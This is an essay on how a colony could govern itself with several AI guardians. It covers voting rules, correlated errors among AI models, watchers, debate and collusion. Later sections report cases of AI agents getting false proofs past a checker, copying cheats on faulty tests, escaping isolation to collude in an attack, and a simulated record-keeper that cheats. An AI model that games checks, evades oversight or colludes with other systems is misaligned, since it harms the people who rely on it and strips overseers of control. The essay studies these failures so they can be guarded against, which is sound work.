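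Three guardians can't tie on a yes-or-no question, but they can still split three ways over whether to operate on a child, give drugs or wait. If C breaks down, the colony is back to two guardians, with 9.5 percent of decisions stuck, and can never meet a rule that requires three votes. Sending five guardians would leave three after two breakdowns, but the colony would need rules for changing the thresholds.

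The usual remedy is a deadline with a default. In the generals problem, a general who receives no order retreats. The colony would need defaults, such as "keep the embryos" or "close the valve", for each kind of decision. It would also need clocks that agree closely enough for everyone to know when time is up. A guardian that prefers the default could get its way by stalling. The guardians could instead take turns holding a casting vote, which prevents stalling but leaves the hardest decisions to one guardian. Once some colonists have grown up, they could break ties.

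### The device that counts

Adding guardians doesn't help if the device that counts their votes fails. If it sticks on yes, every proposal passes, however the guardians vote. But the device can be far simpler than a guardian, so engineers have a much better chance of getting it right.

A bare two-of-three circuit has only eight possible combinations of votes, and engineers can check all of them. A device for the colony would also have to check signatures, ignore late or repeated votes, apply the right threshold to each kind of act, and stop counting guardians that had broken down. A small program could do this, and engineers could state its main requirement precisely: send a command only if at least *k* different guardians have signed that exact command before the deadline, and never send it twice. They could then try to prove mathematically that the program always meets the requirement.

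Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the work on seL4, the core of an operating system, at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The work required has since fallen sharply. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its AI model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 widely used software libraries.

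Those proofs cover less than a counting device would need. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that particular test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled computer. A counting device that opened the airlock on a single vote could pass that test. Showing that the device counts correctly would take a further proof. That looks well within reach, since engineers have already proved seL4, a much larger program, correct.

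A mistake in the specification, like the one about oxygen, remains a risk because a proof would not catch it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a software verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specifications and models have become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. If the designers left the word "different" out of the requirement, one guardian could vote three times and the proof would still be valid. The proof also can't stop a cosmic ray from damaging the chip, or a guardian's robot from running a new wire to the airlock motor.

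Some acts could be controlled without a central device to count votes, using an approach like that of the Shuttle's hydraulics. An airlock could have three bolts, each controlled by a different guardian, so that it opens only when all three withdraw theirs. An oxygen line could have three valves side by side, so that any one guardian can let air through. These arrangements would be harder to defeat with a software fault, though a guardian with a cutting tool could still get through a bolt. They also work only for acts that involve a physical mechanism, so they could not control what a guardian teaches in a history lesson.

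### Who sets the question

Even if the guardians are honest and the votes are counted correctly, the outcome can depend on which questions they vote on. Suppose a child has stomach pains, and surgery makes sense only if the child has appendicitis and the surgical robot is working. Guardian A thinks both are true, B thinks the child has appendicitis but the robot is faulty, and C thinks the robot works but the child doesn't have appendicitis. If they vote on each point separately, both pass two to one and the robot operates, but if they vote directly on whether to operate, the proposal fails two to one. Whoever chooses between these procedures therefore decides whether the child has surgery, even though each guardian's views are consistent.

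Theories of voting mostly take the question put to the vote as given. Sah and Stiglitz's committee accepts or rejects the projects that come before it. Lamport and colleagues want to stop a few traitors from causing the generals to adopt a bad plan, but they don't try to define a bad plan.

The colony could let any guardian propose a vote, so that no single guardian could keep a subject off the agenda. Its designers could also write a list of questions that the guardians must answer every month, such as whether any child is losing weight. Both measures depend on somebody thinking of the right question. If neither the designers nor the guardians had considered that 21 percent oxygen might be too little at the habitat's low pressure, the guardians would never vote on it.

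## Why similar guardians fail together

The 0.725 percent error rate for a majority of three guardians is far too low an estimate if they tend to be wrong about the same things. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause makes several supposedly separate systems fail together. In the 1980s researchers measured such failures in programs written by people, and in 2026 several groups measured them in AI systems.

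### Programs written apart

Some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs from a single specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and were told not to discuss the work. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Once every program had passed 200 trial cases, Knight and Leveson ran them on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a well-tested 28th program.

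Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1 percent. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while only about 127 such inputs would be expected if failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, where less than one would be expected, and eight failed together on two inputs. Knight and Leveson estimate that a million such inputs correspond to about 20 years of use, nearly as long as the colony would go without an adult.

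About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent on paper but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by measuring the angle at one of them, and forgot that the angle could be either 0 or 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 37 times and another 231 times, and the second failed on every input where the first did.

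Programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently different errors occurred on the same inputs because those inputs were difficult to handle in several parts of the problem. A very premature baby might be similarly difficult for guardians. One might misread the scan and another miscalculate the dose, so both would recommend the wrong treatment.

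### The dispute over the experiment

The result angered some supporters of the method, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting the result.

Avizienis blamed the faults on a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of them. Knight and Leveson replied that their average program failed on only 0.07 percent of inputs, a lower rate than in any of the UCLA experiments that had published one. Experience hadn't prevented shared failures either. One participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience made faults that caused failures on the same inputs as the faults of a student with none.

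The critics also had a rival result from a UCLA study of six programs in six languages. Among the 82 faults that the team removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson objected to counting identical faults, since different faults can cause failures on the same input. They added that the UCLA specification had told programmers which algorithms to use, which left little room for the programs to differ.

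Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a vote goes wrong only if most versions give the *same* wrong answer. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that gives no answer has failed too. Joseph's distinction matters in the colony, where a deadlock over a school lesson would usually do less harm than a bad lesson. But the distinction doesn't help with yes-or-no questions, because two guardians that are both wrong must have given the same answer.

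The best evidence for Knight and Leveson's position is a replication in which a NASA-led team ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and again found that the failures were not independent. The programmers had used a method close to UCLA's, and the team included John Kelly, one of Knight and Leveson's critics.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the original experiment with AI coding agents from several companies as the programmers. They gave the agents the same specification, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 trial cases. Over a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Some failures overlapped strongly even between programs from different agents or in different languages.

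Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures they found to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought that none of theirs came from flaws in their specification. This matters for a colony because designers could fix an ambiguous specification before launch, but that would not help with a problem that is hard for every guardian.

### A backup with the same flaw

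Identical programs fail in the same way, and such a failure destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket on June 4, 1996. Separately written programs at least have a chance of failing differently.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes two units with identical hardware and software that measured the rocket's motion, one active and one on standby. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the standby unit shut down, and the active unit followed almost immediately. The rocket lost its guidance, veered off course, broke up and exploded.

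The hardware in both units was working. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, and engineers had left some of its conversions of measurements between number formats unprotected because they believed the numbers could never grow too large. One number did grow too large on Ariane 5's trajectory, in a calculation that wasn't needed after lift-off. The software then switched the unit off, as its specification required for any such error, on the assumption that the hardware had failed and the other unit would take over.

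The Inquiry Board blamed a culture of planning only for random hardware failures. A third identical unit would have hit the same error, so a vote among the three would not have saved the rocket. The Board suggested the units could have kept supplying their best estimates instead of stopping. In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised to stop the software from shutting down the processor after detecting a fault, and to test the units on simulated flight paths.

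A colony could lose three guardians in the same way. Suppose the designers copied the air controller from an earlier habitat and programmed it to shut down if it measured a pressure outside the expected range. If the new habitat reached such a pressure, all three guardians would shut down together, each leaving the air supply to the other two.

### How many votes a panel is worth

AI systems that answer questions for themselves also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine AI models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority answer from 100 people. For every pair of models, Kohli calculated the error correlation *φ*, which is 0 if two models are wrong on the same cases no more often than chance and 1 if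 they are always wrong on the same cases. The average was 0.391.

This correlation can be turned into an effective number of votes, meaning how many fully independent voters would carry the same information. When *n* independent votes are averaged, the random variation in the average is 1/*n* of the variation in one vote. If every pair of voters has correlation *φ*, the fraction is (1 + (*n* − 1)*φ*)/*n* instead. The effective number is the inverse of that fraction:

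*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*φ*)

For Kohli's panel this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Three guardians with the same correlation would be worth 1.68 votes, and five would be worth 1.95. No number of guardians would be worth more than 1/*φ*, or about 2.6 votes. By Hein and Baxter's estimate for a probe of the 2050s, going from three guardians to five would add about 520 tonnes to the mission and roughly a quarter of a vote.

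The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best single judge was right 71.8 percent of the time. A majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94 percent of the time. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel. Kohli gave more weight to the more accurate judges, but this barely helped. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike, raising the correlation to 0.456.

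This is a weaker argument for sending one guardian than it looks. Kohli could identify the best judge only by knowing the right answers, and nobody has those for raising a colony. A panel protects designers who can't tell which candidate is best. In a counterexample, *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), 21 AI judges (seven models with three sets of instructions each) checked labels on shopping data at Amazon. Their errors had a similar correlation, 0.36, and the panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet no single judge beat it. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the panel, because most of the labels it agreed with counted as correct without human review.

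The two studies also give different evidence on how far to trust unanimity. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1 percent of them. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02 percent. At Amazon, an expert checked 100 unanimous verdicts and overturned none. Product descriptions may offer fewer ways to mislead every judge. A colony's guardians would face both kinds of question and might not be able to distinguish them.

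### The limit for very large groups

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, work out what happens as a correlated committee grows. In their model, each member's judgement on a case is the sum of a part that everyone shares and a part of its own. Adding members averages out the individual parts, but the shared part stays. If each member is right with probability *p*, the error rate of an endlessly large majority settles at

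Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*ρ*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *x*, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and *ρ* is the correlation between members' underlying judgements. For *p* = 0.8 and *ρ* = 0.6, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 0.842, and dividing by √0.6, or 0.775, gives 1.087. A standard bell-curve variable falls below −1.087 about 14 percent of the time, so even an unlimited number of members would reduce the error rate only from 20 percent to 14 percent.

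The correlation of 0.6 is realistic. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions were correct. Freely downloadable models from different families had average correlations of 0.58 to 0.60. Kohli's lower figure of 0.391 measures the correlation between final verdicts, while Li and Hai's figures measure the correlation between the judgements behind them. For voters who are right 80 percent of the time, 0.6 on Li and Hai's scale corresponds to about 0.37 on Kohli's.

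Guardians that were right 95 percent of the time would do better, but with *ρ* at 0.6, even an unlimited number of them would still be wrong 1.7 percent of the time, more than twice the 0.725 percent for three independent guardians.

Adding copies of one guardian would barely improve such judgements. When Li and Hai took three answers from the same model, with some randomness in its word choice, the median correlation was 1.00. Combining the three answers by vote reduced the average loss by only 0.001, on a scale where missing every good proposal gives a loss of 1.

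### What unanimity is worth

Shared errors also change which voting rule the colony should use. Suppose the three guardians are either all right or all wrong on 39.1 percent of questions, and err independently on the rest. Each is still wrong 5 percent of the time, and their errors now have the same correlation as those of Kohli's judges. Real guardians would share errors in a less regular pattern, but this example is easy to calculate.

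| Votes needed | Bad proposals passed if errors are independent | Bad proposals passed if errors are correlated | Good proposals blocked if errors are independent | Good proposals blocked if errors are correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 14.3% | 10.6% | 0.0125% | 2.0% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.725% | 2.4% | 0.725% | 2.4% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0125% | 2.0% | 14.3% | 10.6% |

A majority vote still has half the error rate of a single guardian. Unanimity weakens much more, since it let through one bad proposal in 8,000 when errors were independent and now lets through one in 51. The rule that one vote can close a leaking valve weakens equally, because all three guardians now miss the same leak one time in 51.

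With these correlated errors, three yes votes multiply the odds that a proposal is good by only about 46, compared with 6,859 if the errors were independent. Discarding the embryos requires a factor of 1,000, given the prior odds and the stakes, so a unanimous vote is not enough. The guardians should leave the embryos frozen until there are adults to decide.

In this example, the point where unanimity becomes better than a majority stays at a ratio of 19, but in Li and Hai's model it can move. When they chose voting thresholds for committees of real models, allowing for correlation changed the choice in 40.9 percent of cases, but the benefit was modest. On their scale, majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Matching the threshold to the severity of each error, while still assuming independence, reduced this to 52.50, and allowing for correlation reduced it to 50.77. Designers who know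 little about the correlation would still gain most of the benefit by judging the severity of each error correctly.

Unanimity can even be a warning. Suppose real thaws leave messy evidence that guardians weigh differently, while every guardian that reads a faulty freezer record believes it. A unanimous vote to discard the embryos would then be more suspicious than a vote with a few dissenters. Li and Hai show that this can happen in very large committees when errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. With only three guardians, the pattern would be much harder to notice.

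### Difference against accuracy

Results so far suggest that buying each guardian from a different company doesn't reliably prevent them from making similar errors. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different developers. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a change of maker may help so little. They study the case where two checkers both accept the same false claim, so that neither raises an alarm. If the checkers accept falsehoods with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ* (measured on the verdicts, as Kohli does), the probability that both accept a given falsehood is

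*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Using a different maker reduces only the second.

Suppose two guardians each accept 20 percent of the false claims they receive, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. They will both accept 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16, or about 9.8 percent, of the false claims. The table compares three ways of changing the pair.

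| Pair of guardians | Error rates | Correlation | Falsehoods both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same maker | 20% and 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different makers, equally accurate | 20% and 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Different makers, second one less accurate | 20% and 30% | 0.26 | 10.8% |
| Same maker, both more accurate | 10% and 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |

Halving the error rates helps far more than changing the maker, and a different but less accurate partner makes matters worse.

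Gorbett and colleagues measured the two average correlations in the table using 15 models from five families. They read the models' verdicts with probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of falsehoods fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. This was partly because two of the families had only one model each, and those two models happened to be less accurate.

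Individual pairs varied much more than these averages, from 0.5 to 29 percent, so designers would do better to test specific pairs of guardians together than to judge them by their makers. Such tests normally require questions with known answers, but Gorbett and colleagues can catch some shared errors without known answers by asking paired questions.

### What could make guardians differ

Using models from different makers is at least better than using one model several times. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve AI models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. Voting among three programs achieved 43 percent of the improvement that independence would have given, but less than 30 percent when one model wrote all three. The choice of model mattered much more than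 the language or the wording of the instructions. In Scarinci and colleagues' study, three judges from different families were right 91.8 percent of the time, compared with 89.9 percent for one family given three sets of instructions.

Separate training data might do more, but none of these studies trained models on deliberately different material. Ron and colleagues list overlapping training text as one possible reason their agents were alike. Separating the data would be hard for guardians, because human writing about raising children contains widely shared mistakes, and both halves of a split could include them. Each guardian would also know less, so it might be wrong more often.

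Designers could also include a guardian from an earlier generation. According to research that Gorbett and colleagues cite, models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so an older guardian might disagree with newer ones more often. But many of its disagreements would be mistakes. It would be worth including only if it caught enough of the newer guardians' errors to outweigh its own, and nobody has measured that for anything like child-rearing.

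Separate hardware and locations have a firmer basis but a narrower purpose, which is to prevent one physical event from disabling every guardian. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Three guardians in one equipment room could fail in the same fire or cooling leak, so each should have its own module, power supply and radiators. Physical separation would not change a guardian's judgment about when a child needs surgery.

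Different sensors might change what a guardian concludes, because a faulty program often fails only on very particular inputs. In *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, Knight (1987) reports a pilot study with Paul Ammann in which they reran faulty programs from the missile experiment after moving the radar points by distances too small to matter in practice. The programs then usually gave the right answer for some faults but usually failed again for others. Guardians that watched a child through different cameras might avoid some errors in a similar way, but this is only a hope, since the study involved small programs and simple numerical inputs. Different sensors would not help with the mistaken definition of safe air as 21 percent oxygen, because a slightly different reading would still be close to 21 percent.

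Different specifications could help catch that mistake. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which two independent specifications were checked against each other mathematically, which exposed faults before anyone wrote the programs. If one team of designers defined safe air by the percentage of oxygen and another by the pressure of oxygen, comparing their definitions at 70 percent of Earth's sea-level pressure would reveal the conflict. The teams would have to work independently. In another project that Knight and Leveson mention, one person wrote all three specifications, which differed only in language.

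People may be a better source of independent votes than more machines. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of question, about twice as many as the nine AI judges. But those annotators had grown up in different homes, while the example colony's 40 adults learned nearly everything from their guardians and might have learned the guardians' mistakes too.

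The guardians would also keep influencing each other after landing. If they pooled their lessons and experiences, they could lose some of the differences their designers had built into them. They might even cooperate deliberately, which the formulas for shared error don't cover.

### From test questions to a childhood

These correlations come from tests in which models judged sentences, checked claims or wrote short programs, usually in a single attempt, and researchers could compare the results with an answer key. A guardian would make thousands of connected decisions about the same child, and some of its mistakes might not show for 20 years. So it would be wrong to treat 1.68 as the number of votes that three real guardians would have.

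The true figure could be higher or lower. Guardians that had cared for different children for decades might come to judge differently, which would reduce the correlation. But they would all have been trained before launch by people who had never seen the colony, and anything those people overlooked could mislead every guardian at once. Kohli's figure also depends on the models tested, which included GPT-4o and others that newer systems had overtaken by late 2026. Still, in all these experiments, with students in the 1980s and AI systems in 2026, failures overlapped more than they would by chance. Designers therefore have no evidence from these simpler cases to support assuming that guardians would fail independently.

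### What voting still removes

Voting reduced failures considerably even in the experiments that showed that the programs did not fail independently. In the Reply, Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 700 per million inputs for a single program and 40 per million for three programs voting. That is a 17-fold improvement, although independent programs would have failed only about once per million. In the NASA experiment the rate fell from 6,000 to 200 per million. Ron and colleagues' AI-written programs improved less, from 387 to 131 per million on average, but 68 percent of the possible groups of three had no failures.

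A majority vote helps most with faults that affect one guardian at random, such as a burnt-out processor, a memory error that the check bits missed, or an occasional misread chart. Suppose again that each guardian is wrong 5 percent of the time. If one percentage point of that comes from mistakes all three share and the rest is random, a majority vote reduces the error rate to about 1.5 percent. If four points are shared, the vote reduces the error rate only to about 4 percent.

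A vote also shows which guardian disagrees with the other two. If guardian B's memory were failing, B would start losing votes it used to win, and the other two could have it tested and repaired while they kept running the air supply.

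## Guardians that watch one another

One guardian can act while another inspects its work, reports what it finds and perhaps has the power to halt it. A watcher could catch faults that a vote would miss. Guardians can't vote on how to comfort a frightened child, for example, but a second guardian could listen to the conversation and object if the first one threatened the child. This arrangement would also give the guardians new ways to fight each other or cover for each other.

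### What a watcher can do

A guardian that votes has to work out its own answer before anything happens, whereas a watcher can check answers afterwards and review only a sample. Suppose it reviews a random 5 percent of guardian A's conversations with children. If A has mistreated children in 60 conversations, the chance that the watcher has reviewed none of them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. Spot checks are therefore good at finding repeated misconduct, if the watcher recognises it, but they are little use against a single irreversible act such as discarding the embryos.

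Reports help only if somebody acts on them. In 2026 Google DeepMind set 100 AI agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures, and one agent found a way to get false proofs past the automatic checker. According to the technology site tbreak, the trick spread through a shared library, and the swarm "solved" its last 34 problems in 27 minutes. Fourteen percent of the agents cheated, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. About 24 percent audited the fakes, warned other agents or filed complaints, but had no way to stop the cheating. The forum user skybrian adds, in *a case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, that nobody was monitoring the complaint box.

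A power to halt would deal with this, but watchers make mistakes too. If a guardian takes 1,000 actions a day and a watcher wrongly stops one in 1,000, the colony gets one needless halt a day. If either of two watchers could call a halt, there would be about two a day. If both had to agree, and they erred independently, a needless halt would happen about once in three years, but one faulty watcher could then block a halt that was needed. A halt must also leave people safe, so halting the oxygen plant would have to mean returning it to the last setting the guardians agreed on.

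### Three layouts for the example colony

Suppose the example colony has three equal guardians, A, B and C, that can each do every job. They take turns running the colony, a month at a time, and the two off duty inspect the one on duty. The inspectors see the same readings and proposals as the acting guardian, and they understand the work because they did it recently. They report to each other and to the grown colonists. Taking turns makes it hard to hide anything for long, since the acting guardian hands its affairs to another every month. But an inspector that will soon be inspected itself has a reason to be lenient.

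The designers could instead divide the roles, with A running life support, B the school and C the records. To hide a low oxygen reading for long, A would have to display a false figure, C would have to store it, and B would have to avoid teaching the children how to test the air. But each guardian would know about the others' work mainly from what they told it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined teams of AI agents that each held private information, and found no case of an agent going back to a source to check a teammate's factual claim. Some agents noticed discrepancies and did nothing. B would probably accept A's oxygen figure too, unless the designers gave B its own sensor and required it to compare the readings.

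Keeping the records could be the most dangerous of the three roles, although it sounds the most harmless. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town where ten AI agents belonged to three organisations and could steal from or intimidate each other. One organisation blocked forbidden acts, held the only log and judged complaints. While it was honest, no crimes occurred. When the researchers programmed it to cheat, it let its own side commit 71 crimes, upheld none of the 42 complaints that agents filed, and upheld all 55 of its own false accusations against innocent agents. The same cheats failed completely when every organisation checked a shared record for itself. Two of the three researchers designed that record system, and the agents had no way to attack it, but letting one party keep the log and judge the complaints is dangerous however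 well the alternative works.

In the third layout, guardian A runs everything, and a passive inspector receives copies of the readings, logs and conversations. The inspector controls no machines and can speak only to colonists, so it can't seize the air supply or close a door on somebody by mistake. It would need its own sensors and a power supply that A can't cut. For the first 21 years, though, it would have nobody suitable to report to. Telling a seven-year-old that the guardian is lying about the air would frighten the child without enabling anyone to fix the problem.

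| Layout | What the watcher sees | Who hears its report | If two accuse each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal guardians | Everything the acting guardian sees | The other guardians and grown colonists | The third guardian can break the tie |
| Divided roles | What the other roles pass on, plus its own sensors if it has any | The other guardians and grown colonists | Whoever holds the air or the records has an advantage |
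| Passive inspector | Copies of readings, logs and conversations | Colonists only | Colonists must choose, and A stays in charge meanwhile |

### When two guardians accuse each other

Suppose guardian A announces that guardian B has hidden a dangerous oxygen reading, and B replies that A invented the story to get rid of B. The 40 adult colonists learned their chemistry from these same guardians. If a guilty guardian always answers a true accusation with a false one, the colonists learn that one guardian is lying but not which. If they trusted both equally before, they should still think each is equally likely to be the liar.

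Simple rules for resolving accusations between two guardians work badly. If the colonists believe whichever guardian speaks first, one that plans to take over will accuse first. The colonists can suspend both guardians only if the colony can run without them.

A third guardian helps, provided it has its own evidence. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' shared system, a complaint succeeded only if every organisation except the accused's confirmed it. Under this rule, the accuser would be the only judge if there were two guardians, but with three, both of the others would have to confirm a charge, so one lying guardian could not convict another.

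The accuser may also need protection. In an earlier experiment with the same town, one agent, whose instructions encouraged conflict, committed most of the crimes, and agents who had successfully reported crimes became victims themselves dozens of times. Under the dishonest host, the victims kept filing complaints, but none proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation, although the rules allowed it. All these agents used the same AI model, and agents using other models might behave differently, but designers would be unwise to assume that honest guardians will organise their own defence.

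The colonists could transfer the oxygen plant from A and B to C or to a simple controller, and leave the other duties unchanged while they investigate which guardian is lying.

### Debate before a weaker judge

An investigation could take the form of a debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Each system tries to win, so each has a reason to point out the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that experiments must settle whether this is true in any given setting.

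The judge can settle a dispute without understanding all of it. Suppose A claims that the oxygen plant produced a certain total last year, and B says the total is false. A must state the total for each half of the year, and B must say which half is wrong. They then split that half in the same way, and after nine rounds they have narrowed the dispute to a single day. The colonists only have to check that day's entry and some addition. Irving and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the game, a judge capable only of quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class. These are the problems that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed an enormous amount of time.

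The method fails if the colonists can't see the final entry, or if whoever wrote it lied. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody reveals the coin. They also worry that people may keep believing what they already believed.

Early experiments gave the judges reliable evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges chose between two answers about a story they hadn't read. Human debaters who had read it could show them short, verified quotations. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 percent after questioning a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 took the place of the human debaters and advisers.

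AI debaters did better the following year. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges also answered questions about stories they hadn't read. They were right 88 percent of the time after reading debates and 60 percent without any help, according to the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024). AI judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. This matters for a colony because a lone guardian is a single adviser, and likely a very persuasive one. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that later work on mathematics, coding and logic found smaller gains from debate.

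The newest experiments with people are closer to the colony's problem, since the judges had no verified text. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known developments in science and technology. About half of them started with a false belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser produced no improvement. Small groups did best when members voted separately after the debate and confident judges' votes counted for more, which raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussion afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Weaker AI judges improved much less consistently, so a simple machine may not be a good substitute judge while the colonists are children.

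An accuracy of 58 or even 65 percent is far too low for deciding who controls the air, and colonists who all had the same teachers might do worse. A debate would be more useful for working out which reading to check than for deciding which guardian to believe. Debate might also help before launch. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that training AI systems through debate made them less likely to exploit flaws in how the judge scored them.

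### Would capable guardians join forces?

Debate and inspection both fail if the guardians secretly cooperate. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler argues that collusion among AI systems that answer questions "can readily be avoided". He asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for a self-interested superintelligence. In his view, a conspiracy is harder to maintain when it has many members with different knowledge, abilities and roles.

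Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, rejected this in a 2022 exchange with Drexler. Yudkowsky expects that 20 systems much smarter than people would find a way to cooperate if they could all do better that way than by betraying one another. Each could model the others' reasoning and cooperate with those it expected to cooperate in return. People couldn't join the coalition because they couldn't model the machines well enough. The systems wouldn't need to share goals. Two guardians that wanted entirely different futures for the colony might both prefer a coin toss for control of it to being switched off.

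A calculation shows where Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree. Suppose a successful plot is worth 100 points to each guardian, an exposed plot is worth nothing, and each guardian is 90 percent likely to keep the secret. With three guardians, staying silent is worth 100 × 0.9², or 81 points, to each. With 20, it is worth 100 × 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5 points. A reward of 20 points for informing would therefore break the larger plot but not the smaller one, which supports Drexler. But if the guardians could predict each other so well that each was 99.9 percent sure of every other, silence in the group of 20 would be worth 98 points, which supports Yudkowsky.

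The colony is a hard case for Drexler's approach. Because of their weight, there would be few guardians, and they would work together for decades and come to know each other well. Drexler mainly has in mind systems that answer questions or do bounded tasks without lasting aims, whereas a guardian has to pursue a child's welfare for 20 years. Yudkowsky's argument also has a gap here, since it assumes that every guardian would gain from the plot. A guardian that wanted the children to grow up free would have nothing to gain by joining, and one such guardian could be enough to expose the plot.

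In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them then attacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days, according to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, which draws on an investigation by the evaluation group METR. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence that any agent tried to raise the alarm, possibly because only agents already looking for ways to cheat were likely to find the message board the agents used to communicate.

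This may not have been the coalition Yudkowsky predicted, though it looks like one. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) explains the attack with a model in which the agents made no agreement, and each decided separately to attack once discoveries on the board had made attacking seem worthwhile. In the DeepMind swarm, about a quarter of the agents objected. None of these agents was far more capable than the people overseeing it, so the incidents don't establish what Yudkowsky's 20 systems would do.

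### Bad habits that spread without a plot

Guardians could also corrupt each other by example. Vaid found that agents copy a teammate's cheating, and a watcher may not stop this by rejecting the cheat, because a rejected cheat still shows others how to do it. Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the team's records cheated too.

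After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 82 percent of agents cheated if the records showed that an earlier cheat had been accepted, compared with 20 percent if the records showed no verdict on it. Repeating the warning reduced cheating. In one experiment without accepted cheats, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and two after a second. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

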